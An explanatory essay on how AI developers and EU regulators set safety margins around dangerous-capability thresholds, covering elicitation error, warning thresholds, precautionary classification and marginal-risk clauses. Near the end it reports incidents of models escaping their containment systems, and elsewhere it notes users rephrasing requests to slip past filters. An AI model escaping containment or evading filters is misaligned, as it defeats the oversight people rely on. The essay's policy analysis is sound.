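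The meaning of a zero cost is also unclear. The cost model learns from comparisons between replies, which determine only the differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but put many more replies above zero. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that push the costs of harmful replies up and those of harmless replies down. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out. Without them, a cutoff at zero may be above or below the true limit, and a confidence interval for the average cost doesn't account for this.

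The guarantee also assumes that people will give the model the same kinds of prompts as the test did. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, or that harmful prompts may become more common. The accepted risk also applies only to one model tested once. A developer who trains and tests new models until one passes could end up with an unsafe one, like the producer who tests an item until it passes.

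## Safety margins in decisions to release AI models

Before releasing a new language model, the largest developers compare evidence about it with a threshold they wrote down beforehand. A *capability threshold* describes something a model can do, such as giving an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. A *risk threshold* limits how likely and how severe the resulting harm may be. If the model is below the threshold, the developer can release it. If not, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, or holds the model back.

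Customers also pay for capability. The knowledge of biology that helps a medical researcher can also help an attacker, so a better model tends to be closer to the threshold. Crossing the threshold is expensive because it requires extra safeguards, which take time to build and sometimes block legitimate users. A developer that stops well short of the threshold loses customers to competitors that stop just below it. The threshold therefore has a high shadow price, and the most profitable model that needs no extra safeguards is one just below the threshold.

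Developers also can't measure a model's abilities exactly. They score it on difficult tasks, but a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. Testers use the term *elicitation* for drawing out a model's full ability. When they do this poorly, the score is too low, and repeating the same test gives the same low score.

### The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice

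The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that the requirement covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Providers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

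The safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out for the Commission as independent experts, makes a safety margin part of the decision. Under Measure 4.1, a provider generally follows three steps for each systemic risk:

1. It defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and why this is good enough.
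3. It applies these criteria to the model, "incorporating a safety margin."

The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and account for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for example because of poor elicitation of the model's capabilities, and the provider should consider how accurate similar past assessments were. People may also get around the safeguards or switch them off.

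Measure 4.2 allows the provider to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The provider must also act if it can foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the provider reports the details of its margins to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It also reports the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

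The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be or require providers to express risk in numbers, since Measure 3.4 accepts estimates such as "moderate" or "critical". A provider that estimates risk as "moderate" can't subtract five points from it to allow for test error. A template for companies writing their own frameworks, published by METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, also lists "appropriate safety margins" without giving a figure.

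The provider also chooses the tiers, so even a numerical margin can be misleading. Suppose a provider wants to release models that score up to 50 on a test of dangerous skills. It can declare that danger begins at 60 and keep a margin of 10, or declare that danger begins at 70 and keep a margin of 20. The second policy sounds more cautious but accepts the same models. A reported margin is therefore informative only if the provider also justifies where it says danger begins.

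### Warning thresholds below the dangerous level

One way to keep a gap is to set a warning threshold below the level that the developer considers dangerous. Without one, a developer might discover the problem only after crossing that level, and so pause too late. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was an early user of this method. Its 2023 policy tied levels of capability to levels of required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

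By 2024, according to *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, the company was testing models in three areas of risk once they reached four times the computing power of the last model tested. It also retested its most capable model every three months, because developers can improve a model after its main training. A reader who commented on the same post tentatively took the warning line to be at least six times lower in "effective compute" than the dangerous one. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods.)

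If that reading is right, most of the buffer covers growth between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and the tests should start giving a warning at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, and its successor is due for testing at 396. That leaves a factor of only about 1.5 before the dangerous level to cover every error in the tests. If poor elicitation delays the warning until 200 units, a model can pass at 199, and the next test comes at 796, well past the dangerous level.

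Later versions of the policy describe the gap less precisely. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. Someone outside the company couldn't tell from this wording which models were too close. A model beyond a threshold needed stronger safeguards and a follow-up assessment.

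Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, is built around a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, with rules for outside review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, one reason for the change was that two years of experience had made the company less certain about when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. This is a problem for warning thresholds too, because testers who can't tell whether a model has reached one level may have just as much trouble with a level slightly below it.

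Google DeepMind has used a similar method. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 included "alert thresholds", meant to show when a model might reach a critical level of capability before the next round of tests.

### Treating a threshold as reached

A developer can instead assume that a model has crossed the threshold unless the evidence rules this out. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent, a system released in July 2025 that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. In the system card, a safety report published with the system, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It nevertheless treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level that requires extra safeguards. OpenAI took the same approach to cyberattacks in the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model,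 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

Under the ordinary rule, a developer that elicits a model's capabilities poorly gets a low score and can release the model without further safeguards. If the developer instead has to rule out danger, a weak test doesn't help, because it can't rule out much. The gap also widens automatically when the evidence is poorer, because more models remain in doubt.

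But a precautionary classification doesn't prevent the model's release. OpenAI released both models with the additional safeguards, so protection depended on how well those safeguards worked. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests, but determined users find ways to phrase them so that it blocks only 95 percent. Five times as many get through. The developer has been careful about the model's capability but has left no margin for uncertainty about how well the filter works, which is the third kind of uncertainty in Measure 4.1.

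The standard "cannot rule out" also needs a number before anyone can check whether a developer followed it. Evidence rarely rules out a danger completely, so someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Without a number, two developers with the same evidence could make different decisions and both call themselves precautionary.

### What past errors would justify

The few published figures for such gaps don't come from measured errors in the tests. A factor of six in effective compute is an amount of training, and the same amount can produce a large gain in one skill and a small gain in another. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests that companies set the threshold for one level of risk a hundred times lower than the threshold for the next. If the upper threshold were a 1 in 10,000 chance of the harm per year before safeguards, the lower would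 be 1 in a million. But estimates of such rare events could easily be wrong by more than a factor of a hundred.

A developer could use its own record instead. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 60 on some test. The developer retests four earlier models, each a year after its release, using the best prompts and tools anyone has found since. The new scores are 6, 8, 9 and 13 points higher than the scores it relied on at release.

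The average increase is 9 points, so the developer should expect about that much from the next model too. It also needs something for the variation between models, which it knows poorly after only four cases. Assuming that the increases follow a normal distribution, the usual correction for small samples gives:

| Accepted chance that the new model will turn out to be above 60 | Margin | Highest score accepted at release |
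|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 points | 48 |
| 5% | 17 points | 43 |
| 1% | 24 points | 36 |

With 30 earlier models and the same average and spread, the 5 percent margin would be 14 points instead of 17. A developer can also use the table to turn "cannot rule out" into a specific score. If it accepts a 5 percent chance, it can't rule out danger for any model that scores above 43, so its cutoff is the same as if it had set its warning threshold at 43.

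Developers who follow the Code should already have some of this information. Measure 3.5 requires them to keep gathering evidence about a model's capabilities after release, and Measure 4.1 mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The calculation assumes that the next model will gain about as much as the last four did, which a new training method could make false. The results from those four models also don't show whether the danger begins at 60.

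### Why developers rely on judgment

In its first policy, Anthropic gave the most basic reason for relying on judgment, which is that the highest safety levels describe AI systems nobody has built. Anthropic modelled these levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens, but the most dangerous pathogens already exist. The company compared writing such a policy to "building the airplane while flying it." A developer can't observe a hundred AI catastrophes the way an engineer can break a hundred steel bars to learn how their strength varies, and tests of a weaker model may be a poor guide to a stronger one.

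Margins that are too wide also do some harm, because they keep useful models from people who would use them well. Samwald and colleagues encourage providers to find ways to reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value for medicine. Using the same margin for every risk would ignore differences in how much value is lost by reducing each one.

These are good reasons to doubt that any particular number is right, but weaker reasons not to publish one. Nobody could derive the factor of 1.5 for aircraft either, but it was useful because every manufacturer had to meet the same figure and an inspector could check the result. If a developer publishes a margin of 17 points, later evidence can show whether it was wrong and by how much, which is much harder to do for a phrase like "sufficiently far away".

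Critics of the European rules mostly object to how much developers decide for themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a developer testing a model decides what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop. A developer that stops looking for better prompts after a week will usually report a lower score than one that continues for a month. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which would reveal each developer's decisions without prescribing them.

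*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that developers' biological tests are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Most of these tests concern ordinary public release. Programmes that give trusted users special access get less consistent attention, even though such access may change the risk. A safety margin based on the public version of a model may therefore be too small for the version trusted users get.

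### Competitors and regulators

Some developers' frameworks also allow the cutoff to move. Under a "marginal-risk" clause, a developer may accept more risk than it otherwise would if competitors have already released potentially unsafe systems, on the grounds that one more such system adds little to the danger. But suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts 10 percent more risk than the other's latest model carries. After eight releases, the accepted risk has more than doubled, although no single step looked large. The shuttle's engineers moved their standard for damaged seals in a similar way.

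In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This guidance restricts when a developer may move the cutoff but sets no limit on how far it may be moved.

On 2 August 2026, the Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one group of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring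 of models after release.

Official guidance has so far been more specific about who manages risk than about how much margin to keep. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) includes a detailed checklist for assigning responsibility within a company. The checklist concerns Commitment 8 of the Code, not Commitment 4, which covers the safety margin.

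In autumn 2026, the Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models had escaped the systems meant to contain them. The Office asked for details of every such case and of what the companies had changed in their risk assessments as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The answers could help to set the size of a safety margin, because in each escape a safeguard held less well than its developer expected.

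The Office needs accurate answers for this. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, a developer under pressure to release could claim a wide safety margin by reporting a falsely low score.
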